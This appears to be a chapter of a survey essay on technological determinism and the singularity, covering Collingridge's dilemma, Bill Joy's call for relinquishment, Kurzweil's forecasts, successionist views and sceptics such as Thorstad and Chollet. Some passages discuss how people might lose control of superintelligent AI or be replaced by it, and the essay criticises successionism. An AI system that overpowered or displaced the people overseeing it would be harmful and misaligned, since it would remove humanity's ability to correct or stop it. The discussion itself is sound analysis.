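A sceptic could say that these are just stories about organisations protecting their budgets. Winner's answer, quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, was that one should ask "What governs?" as well as "Who governs?" If the requirements of a large system mostly determine what its managers do, replacing the managers will change little. Unlike Ellul's claim, this one can be tested case by case. Winner accepted that people choose and direct some technological changes, and offered to agree with any reader who sent him a list of them.

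### How control slips away

Neither book offers a precise account of why people go along with changes they dislike. Three mechanisms do much of the work.

The first is competition. Suppose two rival countries, A and B, can each build a new weapon, and both would prefer that neither had it. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first in each pair.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
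| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by building, and the same is true of B. So both build and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither government has to be foolish or wicked for it to happen. A treaty that took 2 points from any builder would solve the problem, because holding back would then be the better choice whatever the rival did.

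The problem changes if the technology might escape whoever builds it. Suppose that if either country builds it, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both with −10, and that a second builder doesn't add to the danger. If B holds back, building is worth only 1.2 to A on average (80% of 4, minus 20% of 10), so A should hold back and keep its 3. But if B builds, A faces the disaster anyway. A then gets −2 on average by holding back and −1.2 by building, so it should build. A country that takes the danger seriously will hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, and will build if it doesn't.

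This may be why some people who fear a technology work on it anyway. People's beliefs about the danger therefore also affect how hard the race is to stop. With these payoffs, a government that puts the chance of disaster below about 7% will build even if it is sure that its rival won't. Above that figure, each government mainly needs a way to check what the other is doing.

The second mechanism is dependence. At first people can easily drop a new technology. Then they give up the old way of doing things, lose the skills it required and build other things that rely on the new one. A Skolt family could probably have gone back to skis after the first winter. Once the reindeer had gone wild, only a team of snowmobiles could round them up, and a family without a snowmobile could hardly herd at all. Winner's larger example is electricity. A society that runs its homes and factories on electricity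 has to keep building power plants, mining fuel and repairing the grid, whether or not anyone would choose this system again. People could physically switch it off, but many of them would die.

The third mechanism concerns timing. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes at length. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time they know about the harm, the economy has grown around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car, whose worst problem, a British royal commission thought in its early years, was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. The commission could hardly have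 predicted what cars would do to cities, and by the time this became clear, millions of people lived in places they could reach only by car.

The second half of the dilemma, the difficulty of changing an established technology, is partly political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that as a technology grows, more groups acquire an interest in keeping it. By the time anyone proposed changes to the use of cars, carmakers, road builders and suburban homeowners all had reasons to resist.

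Collingridge thought some control was still possible, and he advised people to prefer technologies that they can correct cheaply if they turn out to be wrong. A power company that builds many small generators, for example, can drop a bad design after a few years, while one that spends a decade building a single enormous plant is stuck with it. This advice is harder to follow when a competitor is gaining an advantage from its own enormous plant. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling connect Collingridge's work with more recent calls for responsible innovation.

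### Bill Joy and relinquishment

In April 2000 Bill Joy applied these worries to the technologies of the new century in *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. He recalled how a conversation with Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar had alarmed him (Joy, 2000).

A passage in Kurzweil's next book troubled Joy most. It describes how people might let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until the decisions become too complicated for people to make. By then, turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". This is the argument from dependence, applied to thinking machines. Joy discovered on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski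 criminally insane but thought the passage deserved an answer.

Joy's own argument was about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that build things molecule by molecule. He thought these three technologies were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because their products could copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, but one robot can become many. An accident with a self-copying device would grow until something stopped it. If the device and its copies each made one copy every hour, there would be nearly 17 million of them after a day.

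Joy saw two further differences between nuclear weapons and the new technologies. To build a nuclear weapon, a government needed rare materials, large sites and secret information. Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, so a small group or even one person could cause mass destruction. Governments had also developed nuclear weapons in military laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies to sell, so commercial pressure would drive the work forward even in peacetime.

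Joy rejected the defences he considered. He thought an artificial immune system against runaway nanomachines might attack living things, and colonising space would leave most people behind. He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant choosing not to develop technologies that are too dangerous and not to pursue some of the knowledge behind them. His precedent was the United States, which gave up biological weapons partly because it realised that other countries and terrorists could easily copy them. To enforce relinquishment, he wanted inspections, a code of conduct for scientists like the Hippocratic oath, and engineers willing to blow the whistle.

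The same features that made these technologies frightening to Joy also make relinquishment hard to enforce. Inspectors can find a uranium plant much more easily than a file on someone's computer. Joy admitted that verification gets harder as forbidden work comes to resemble legitimate work, and that the inspections he had in mind would require people to give up some privacy and companies some of their secrets. Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course.

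Some of Joy's forecasts have not held up. He thought the breakthrough needed for general-purpose molecular machines was quite likely within twenty years, and nobody has made it. He was about half right to contrast AI with conspicuous nuclear facilities. Training the most capable models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are just as conspicuous. But a trained model is a file, and anyone who obtains it and enough computers can run copies of it. An inspector would therefore have a much better chance of controlling the training of a model than its spread.

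### People who find choice at every step

Within weeks, John Seely Brown, who was chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher, accused Joy of tunnel vision in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000). In the 1950s, enthusiasts had expected every house to have its own small nuclear reactor, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties slowed nuclear power "to a crawl". Genetically modified crops had looked unstoppable a year before Joy's essay appeared, but then consumers boycotted them and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Brown and Duguid also thought that people can respond to a frightening prediction in ways that prevent it from coming true. They thought Joy's essay might prove wrong for this reason, and thanked him for raising the alarm.

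Their examples are weaker than they seem. Nuclear power slowed partly because it was expensive, and two of the forces they list were the neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, where reactors had already failed. People can learn only from accidents they survive, and Joy argued that the first accident with replicators might be too large to survive. Protests had a large effect on where genetically modified crops spread, but didn't stop them. Most of the world's soybeans are now genetically modified, while farmers in the European Union grow very few modified crops of any kind.

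Brown and Duguid also reassured readers that robots were hampered by an "inability to learn in any significant way", and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching the common sense of a five-year-old. Those claims were reasonable in 2000 but are no longer reassuring. But their argument about society doesn't depend on them. In a longer version of the reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they granted that self-replication is a real problem and objected mainly to the idea that technology's course is unavoidable.

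Historians and sociologists have made a more detailed case against autonomous technology by studying how particular machines got their designs. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker (1984) used the example of the bicycle. People at the time disagreed about what a bicycle was for, so the modern design with two equal wheels was not bound to replace the high-wheeled penny-farthing, even if it seems obviously better in hindsight. Young men liked the penny-farthing because it was fast and good for sport and showing off. Women and older men wanted transport and found it dangerous, and many people thought it improper for a woman to ride one at all.

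Pinch and Bijker call this interpretative flexibility, meaning that different groups saw different machines in the same object and so disagreed about what would improve it. They use "closure" for the point at which the disagreement ends and one design comes to seem obvious. The air-filled tyre helped bring this about. Its makers offered it as a cure for vibration, which racing cyclists didn't consider a problem, and spectators laughed at it. Then riders using it began to win races. The racers now wanted it too, because it solved a different problem, how to go faster.

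Ellul could reply that the tyre won by being more efficient, but it did so only after people had settled, for the time being, what a bicycle should be efficient at. A better objection is that social constructionists choose which groups to study and tend to notice those that could make themselves heard. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later review of this work, draws on organisational sociology and political economy to include the structures that give some groups much more influence than others. Being a relevant group did little to help the poorer Skolt families.

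Donald MacKenzie examined a harder case in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. Over three decades, American missiles went from missing their targets by kilometres to missing by roughly a hundred metres. MacKenzie found that engineers and officers had to fight for this improvement, though it looks like technology following its own path, driven by an arms race. The US Air Force wanted great accuracy to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. The Navy, which at first planned to threaten cities from submarines, needed much less. Engineers in civil aviation used the same basic technology but soon had as much accuracy as the airlines wanted, so they worked on cost and reliability. He concluded that missiles grew more accurate because powerful organisations kept wanting and paying for accuracy, and that they could have wanted something else.

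MacKenzie's history refutes the idea that a technology develops along a path fixed in advance. It is weaker evidence against the argument from competition, because the people who made the choices were often worried about what the other side was doing. In the payoff table, too, both countries choose freely and get an outcome that neither wanted.

### From railways to superintelligence

Most arguments for fearing superintelligence are about what the machine would do. They don't explain why anyone would build it if the danger is so great, or why everyone else wouldn't switch it off. Competition helps explain why people would build it, and dependence helps explain why they would leave it running. Collingridge's dilemma suggests that there may not be enough evidence to persuade everyone until it is too late to act easily.

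But the older view gives no reason to expect extinction. The Skolts lost much of their equality and many of their reindeer, but they survived. Predicting that everyone will die requires the separate claims about goals and resistance that Yudkowsky and others defend. We also can't predict from the three mechanisms whether people will lose control of a particular technology. All three applied to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, yet people slowed nuclear power and kept modified crops out of most European fields. The thesis of autonomous technology is most plausible as a claim about what tends to happen when nobody tries hard to prevent it.

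Believing the stronger thesis may itself do harm. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) cites historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who point out that even if technology doesn't drive history, the belief that it does has "real consequences" when powerful people hold it. In the example with the 20% risk of disaster, each country holds back as long as it expects the other to. If someone convinces both governments that nobody can stop the technology, both will build it.

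## The case for welcoming machines that surpass us

After Bill Joy published his warning, he and Ray Kurzweil often appeared together as the pessimist and the optimist. Kurzweil wrote in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that he usually ended up defending Joy. When a Nobel laureate on one panel said that self-copying nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that they needed a century of progress at the current rate. But he said the rate was doubling every decade, so that progress would take only 25 years. Those 25 years ended in 2026, and nobody has built such a machine.

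Kurzweil expected most of what frightened Joy, but he welcomed it. Others welcome it too, but they disagree about what would happen to people. Kurzweil expects us to merge with the machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec was content for machines to take our place. The heads of AI companies mostly say that people can stay in charge and enjoy the benefits.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law starts from a feedback loop. People use the best tools they have to make better ones, so each improvement speeds up later ones. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in it, which speeds up its progress further. Any method eventually reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, but then engineers switch to another, such as transistors. The long-term curve of progress is therefore a chain of S-shaped curves, each flattening as the next begins to rise.

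His best evidence is the price of computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by the number of instructions per second that $1,000 would buy. This number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. The trend had begun before Moore's law and held through four changes of technology, so he expected it to continue after chipmakers could no longer shrink transistors.

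Computing kept getting cheaper, but more slowly than he expected. The research group Epoch AI found in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022) that the computing power a dollar buys in the graphics chips used for AI doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. That is a 64-fold gain in fifteen years, compared with almost 33,000-fold if it had doubled every year. AI advanced quickly over the same period partly because companies spent far more on chips.

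Kurzweil's law also covers technological progress as a whole. He claimed that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting the first decade at twice that rate, the second at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times for the tenth gives roughly this figure. Computing can be measured in dollars and instructions per second, but nobody has a unit for progress as a whole. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil relied on lists of milestones instead.

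### Who chooses the milestones

He took fifteen lists of major events, from the early universe to the internet, and plotted the time from each event to the next. The gaps shrink steadily towards the present, and on his graph they fall roughly along a straight line.

But people remember recent events better and care more about them, and that alone can make the gaps between the milestones they choose shrink. A monk at Cluny in the year 1000 might have listed the Creation (3952 BC, by Bede's reckoning), the birth of Christ, the coronation of Charlemagne in 800 and the founding of his abbey in 910. With gaps of about 4,000, 800 and 110 years, he too would have thought history was speeding up. The writer Kevin Kelly made a similar objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006).

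The fifteen lists are also less independent than they look. The physicist Theodore Modis compiled most of them, and he writes in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that one consisted of his own guesses. Another came from a Nobel laureate without dates, which Modis added himself. A third came from an assignment a biology professor had posted online for his class. Kurzweil's fifteenth source was the average of thirteen of the others.

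Modis believes that growth in nature follows S-curves, which look exponential until they approach a ceiling. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he wrote that if the exponential pattern continued, 2025 alone would contain more milestones than the whole twentieth century, which it clearly did not. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he added the arrival of AI in 2023 to the list of milestones and concluded that change is now at its peak, with the next comparable milestone due around 2050.

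His curve has the same weakness as Kurzweil's. He assumes that his fourteen main milestones are equally important, and uses the time between one milestone and the next to calculate how much complexity each added. One of his four main lists came from ChatGPT, though he checked and edited it. He also says that the milestones before the Renaissance fit an exponential perfectly well, so the evidence for a peak comes from the last few, which people are most likely to disagree about. In 2005 he used S-curves to predict that internet use would level off at 72% of Americans and, within about ten years, at 33% of people outside the United States and the European Union. More than nine in ten Americans now use it, and so do well over half of people elsewhere. *Making AI Inevitable*, a 2025 history of such forecasts, treats Modis as a "weak" sceptic because he shares Kurzweil's faith in fitting curves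 to history and disputes only which curve to use.

Technology surely changes faster now than it did in the Stone Age, but we can't work out how much faster from a list of milestones, let alone predict the date of the singularity.

### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil deserves credit for giving dates that others can check. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the years 2009 and 2019 in detail. By one of his own counts, 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 were correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, recruited volunteers to grade 172 predictions from the book and published the results in *Assessing Kurzweil*. In the first group of volunteers, 42% of the grades were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A second group graded more harshly, and the corresponding figures were 30% and 57%.

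Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that a later round of grading found 24% true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false. Kurzweil had expected phone calls with three-dimensional images so lifelike that people might not know whether the caller was in the room.

These percentages don't measure how hard the predictions were, and nobody gave a rival forecaster the same test. Kurzweil did better on software than on hardware and biology, and in 1999 it took some foresight to expect neural networks to be widely used twenty years later. But IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* found that his clearest successes were often unoriginal and that many other predictions had so many loopholes that they could hardly fail.

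Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* reports that Ray Kurzweil's 2024 book kept his two most famous predictions, that computers would reach human intelligence in 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. The first date seemed eccentric in 1999, but it no longer does, now that Paul Christiano thinks even superintelligence could arrive before 2029.

In 2016 he expected that, from about 2029, medicine would add a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By April 2026 he had moved the date to 2032, according to the South Korean newspaper report *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려* (이, 2026). He said that people already get back four months for every year they live. That seems too high, since life expectancy in the longest-lived countries rose by only two or three months a year for most of the past century and has risen more slowly recently.

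### Merging with the machines

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that progress "will literally get out of our control", and he called it an illusion that we have our hand on the plug. He wasn't alarmed, because he thought people would by then be partly machine. He now expects brains and AI to begin merging in the early 2030s, with tiny robots entering the brain through its blood vessels. He expects this to make people a million times more intelligent by 2045. In his view, humans can't lose to the machines because the two will have become one civilisation.

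This depends on the merger happening in time. Kurzweil expects machines to reach the human level in 2029, several years before they can enter the brain without surgery. Developers can train a new AI model in months, while a brain implant needs years of trials in volunteers. If an intelligence explosion happened in between, people would still be separate from the machines and weaker than them.

It is also unclear how much of a person would remain after merging with a machine. Kurzweil expects most intelligence to be nonbiological and, by the end of the century, trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence. Only a minuscule part of such a mind would come from a human brain. He thinks the superhuman minds will be "transcendent servants" to people who refuse to merge. He expects these minds to revere their biological origins and to need only a trivial part of their powers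 to look after us. He may be right, but he assumes that they will have goals we would like, which people who fear superintelligence doubt.

### Machines as heirs

Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, cared less about keeping the human part. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that machines would learn to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, and that they would carry on our culture as children do. He thought some people might join them by having a robot surgeon copy their brains into a computer, layer by layer. In *Robot* (1999), he advised people to give these children every advantage and to bow out when they could no longer contribute. He agreed that people would lose control, but he thought this was worth accepting and perhaps no loss at all.

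Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on training machines by reward, holds a similar view. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. He concluded that succession to AI, or to people augmented with it, is inevitable.

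The first step shows that restraint would be hard to arrange, but countries have signed many treaties without a world government. The last step is plausible when one species is far more intelligent than another, though the cleverest humans are rarely the most powerful. People take medicine even though everyone eventually dies, so even if succession were inevitable, it wouldn't follow that we should be pleased about it.

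Sutton thinks it is up to us whether we see the machines as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. He sees a great transition in the history of the universe, from living things that copy themselves without understanding how they work to minds that their designers understand. Today's language models don't fit that last description very well, since even their developers only partly understand them.

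Patel objected that kinship isn't enough, since the Nazis were human and we would still be horrified to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over the world as it is, that humanity's record is poor, and that we shouldn't feel entitled to have things our way because we were here first. He also said that change should be voluntary, but if succession is inevitable, someone who doesn't want to be replaced can't refuse.

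A small movement now supports these ideas. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. According to the article's newsletter edition, the organiser, Dan Faggella, replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some successionists explicitly oppose tormenting or destroying people but are open to digital minds replacing humanity.

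The argument for a worthy successor is strongest if we imagine vast numbers of machine minds living better lives than ours. If total happiness is what matters, theirs could outweigh that of eight billion people. But people who die early are deprived of the rest of their lives, whereas nobody is deprived when a mind is never created. Someone who thinks we owe more to people who already exist won't accept their deaths in exchange for happier machines. Comparing the machines to our children doesn't help much either, because we don't normally expect children to push their parents aside, and most parents hope that their own children will inherit the world.

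The LessWrong post *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* defends a kind of territoriality, the right to go on living and holding power even if someone has "proved" that something else would be better. A commenter called this self-defeating because it is itself a claim about what is best. An aristocrat could have used the same argument to defend his privileges. But reformers asked aristocrats to share their rights with others, while a successor might leave people with no rights at all.

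People who want machines to be worthy successors to humanity still need alignment. We don't know how to tell whether a machine is conscious, and if it isn't, replacing people with it would leave nobody to enjoy the future. Even a conscious machine would be a poor heir if it cared only about maximising some score. Someone who wants a worthy successor should therefore be nearly as worried as Yudkowsky about building superintelligence with today's methods.

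### Cures and abundance

Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic alongside Kurzweil among people with views on the singularity, but Altman and Amodei's main argument is much more practical. They expect superhuman AI to cure diseases and make people rich while people still direct it.

Amodei made the most detailed case in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI system more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields. He thought they could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years, defeating most cancers and nearly all infectious diseases, and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. He argued that a few discoveries account for much of the progress in biology, and that more talented researchers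 could have made many of them sooner. For example, CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, was known for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a tool for editing genes.

Amodei expected medicine to advance more slowly than AI can think, because cells take time to grow, experiments need equipment, and regulators require trials. Treatments that slow ageing are especially slow to test, since researchers may have to wait decades to see whether people live longer. He hoped that better experiments and simulations would shorten these delays, but his estimate of a tenfold speed-up rests on judgement rather than measurement.

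We can roughly calculate how much risk the benefits of superintelligence might justify. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all deaths from the day it arrived. Each year of delay would then mean 60 million preventable deaths. A year's delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If superintelligence prevented only half of all deaths, a reduction of about 0.4 points would be enough. Amodei has put the chance of things going really badly at about 25%, though he didn't mean only extinction, so a year of successful safety work could easily be worth the wait.

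How much risk is worth accepting also depends on whose lives are counted. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom counted everyone who might live in the future, and concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considered only people alive today, most of whom will otherwise die of ageing or disease, and found that they should often accept even a high risk. But almost nobody outside the AI companies and a few governments has a say in whether to take that risk, whereas people can decide for themselves whether to have a risky operation.

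Some of the benefits may not require superintelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has helped biologists greatly, though it cannot make plans or resist being switched off. Anyone who wants to justify the extra danger of superintelligence has to show what it would add to the work of such specialised systems and how much sooner the cures would come.

Altman and Amodei treat the fear of losing control as an engineering problem. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman proposed solving the alignment problem first and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. That order is sensible, but competition makes it hard to follow, which is partly why both men have since called for the whole industry to slow down.

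## The case that no singularity is coming

People who fear a singularity and people who hope for one both assume that it can happen. Many researchers doubt this, but for very different reasons, so a good answer to one objection often doesn't address the others.

### Why growth might slow down

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence. He denies that it would then quickly become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than we are, which most believers in an intelligence explosion expect.

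Even fast growth usually takes years to multiply something by a thousand. It takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years at one doubling every two years. Most models of an explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. In Nick Bostrom's example, the AI's intelligence doubles in the first seven and a half months, reaches a thousand times its starting level shortly before the end of the eighteenth month, and would become infinite at the end of that month.

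Growth like this does occur, but it tends not to last. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a 1960 paper extrapolated it to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive.

Thorstad thinks that anyone who predicts such growth needs unusually strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. One is that good ideas get harder to find once people have found the easy ones. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers had to increase their research effort about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 to keep Moore's law going.

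But the chips did keep improving, and an AI company could add researchers by copying software. Estimates so far differ on whether the extra effort would outpace the extra difficulty.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers make nine tenths of a program's work almost instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the whole program runs only ten times faster. The same arithmetic applies to research. Paul Christiano thinks a roughly twentyfold speed-up is possible, but that would require that no more than 5% of the work, measured by the time it takes today, stay at its present pace.

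Physical limits will end the growth eventually. The transistors in the best chips are about ten atoms wide. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, so an intelligence explosion within days is hard to believe unless it relies on better software for existing chips. But nobody knows whether growth would stop before people lost control. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so intelligence can evidently run on far less power than today's data centres use.

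Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

Whether ability grows exponentially depends heavily on the choice of scale. A lead of 400 points on the chess rating scale means odds of about ten to one, and 800 means a hundred to one, so a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of ability that grows exponentially. METR supplied a fairly good one a year later in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR measured software tasks by how long they take skilled people,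 and found that the length of task AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Recent results have weakened Thorstad's case against exponential growth in ability more than any other part of his paper.

Thorstad also examined the two best-known philosophical arguments for an intelligence explosion. David Chalmers had compared Alan Turing with an average person, and thought a relatively small difference in ability separated someone who designed a computer from someone who designed nothing important. Thorstad makes two fair objections. The first is that one example from the earliest days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, can't show what would happen after many rounds of self-improvement. The second is that the comparison confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have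 been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

Bostrom argued that recalcitrance, the effort that an improvement requires, might fall as a system improved. He supposed that computers had been doubling in capability every eighteen months with roughly constant research effort, but Thorstad points out that the effort rose eighteenfold. The correction is right but weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip grew more than a millionfold, so a machine whose research ability grew in proportion could have supplied far more than the extra effort needed. Thorstad's objection therefore depends on his claim that intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to hardware, and that relationship is much harder to measure.

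In 2024 Thorstad thought it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false. That is now disputed, since Christiano thinks sustained acceleration is more likely than not. But nobody has produced good evidence for growth by a factor of a thousand, and Thorstad is right that people who expect something slower must also explain how a system with excellent hacking skills, money and influence, but no godlike powers, could permanently overpower humanity while governments and rival systems had time to react.

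### What intelligence depends on

Kevin Kelly doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that could grow explosively. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he described it as many separate abilities, which different creatures have in different mixtures. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do, but nobody would call it more intelligent than us. The phrase "a thousand times more intelligent" is therefore dubious. Even if he is right, a system could still surpass people separately at programming, persuasion and planning, and those are the abilities that matter for control.

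Kelly also mocked "thinkism", the belief that a great enough intelligence could solve problems by thought alone. The AI researcher François Chollet made a related argument the same year in an essay claiming that an intelligence explosion is impossible. In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet describes the brain as one part of a system that includes the body, other people and culture, and holds that our environment, rather than our brain, now limits our intelligence. People keep most of what they know outside their heads, so one better brain would change little. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with tools. According to Mind Matters (2018), Chollet expected progress to continue at a linear pace.

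Eliezer Yudkowsky answered François Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower, and Yudkowsky called this a good description of how a human looks to a chimpanzee. A chimpanzee in a university library would not learn physics, so the brain must matter as well as the knowledge available to it. A language model trained on much of what people have written can already draw on a large part of our culture.

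Chollet also appealed to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of solving problems beats any other on average across every possible problem. This annoyed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, because the theorem is a trivial statement about random problems, and the problems people want to solve aren't random.

The point about experiments has held up better. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tried to put numbers on it. In his model, an agent makes discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another, and a more intelligent agent is better at choosing which to test. With probability β it picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is

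β + (1 − β)r

Suppose 10% of hypotheses are productive. An agent with β = 1 succeeds every time and an agent with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the better agent is about five times as fast. Even if productive hypotheses were extremely rare, it would be at most ten times as fast, which is the ratio of the two values of β. Each test also takes just as long for the better agent. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect agent needed 902 units of time to finish in a physical field, where each test took 100 units, and 9.4 units in a digital field, where each test took one.

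These results follow largely from the assumptions. An agent in this model can't invent a quicker test, however intelligent it is, but real scientists often do. Luuk also grants that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital fields. AI research lies in between, since it needs no laboratory but researchers still have to wait for training runs.

AI systems have advanced very quickly in mathematics, which needs no experiments. Klainerman, writing after the flood of AI results in September and October 2026, accepts that many of them are correct but doubts that AI systems can invent the concepts that change a field. One such concept came from Évariste Galois. Niels Henrik Abel had proved that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree, and Galois explained why by studying the symmetries of the solutions, an idea that transformed algebra. Klainerman asks what objective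 could have led an AI system to calculus or quantum mechanics.

Evolution counts against Klainerman's view, because it selected our ancestors for surviving and having children, not for mathematics, yet their descendants invented calculus. An AI system also may not need an idea as deep as Galois's to improve its successor, since much progress in AI has come from patient engineering. The next few years should test Klainerman's view. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, and would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls such predictions irresponsible.

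Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, thought machines lacked the kind of understanding people get from living in a body. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that much human skill can't be reduced to rules. An experienced driver, for example, changes gear without working out when to do it. Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of his day, which relied on explicit rules. But today's systems learn from examples and can often understand a joke or a vague request that nobody wrote a rule for. He later warned against treating every early success as a step towards a thinking machine, which he compared to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon. That warning still applies to anyone who extrapolates from a single benchmark.

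His colleague John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. People outside think the answers come from a native speaker, but the man understands none of them. Searle thought a computer running a program understands no more than this man does. In a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he concluded that computers have no real motives, so we needn't fear that they will rise up and kill us.

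But Searle designed the Chinese room so that its answers would be as good as a Chinese speaker's. If a lack of understanding doesn't change the room's output, it can't protect people from that output. A system that runs a power grid has the same effects whether or not it understands electricity. Searle's argument therefore has little bearing on whether we could stop such machines, though it matters a great deal to anyone who wants machines to succeed humanity.

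### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their case less on what machines can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They reject a fast takeoff, though they describe the essay as a statement of their worldview and don't try to answer every objection.

In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate stages of technological change that people often treat as one. In slides with the same title, Narayanan uses language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product built on them. People then have to start using the product, and firms have to change how they work. Each stage adds delay. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades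 later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

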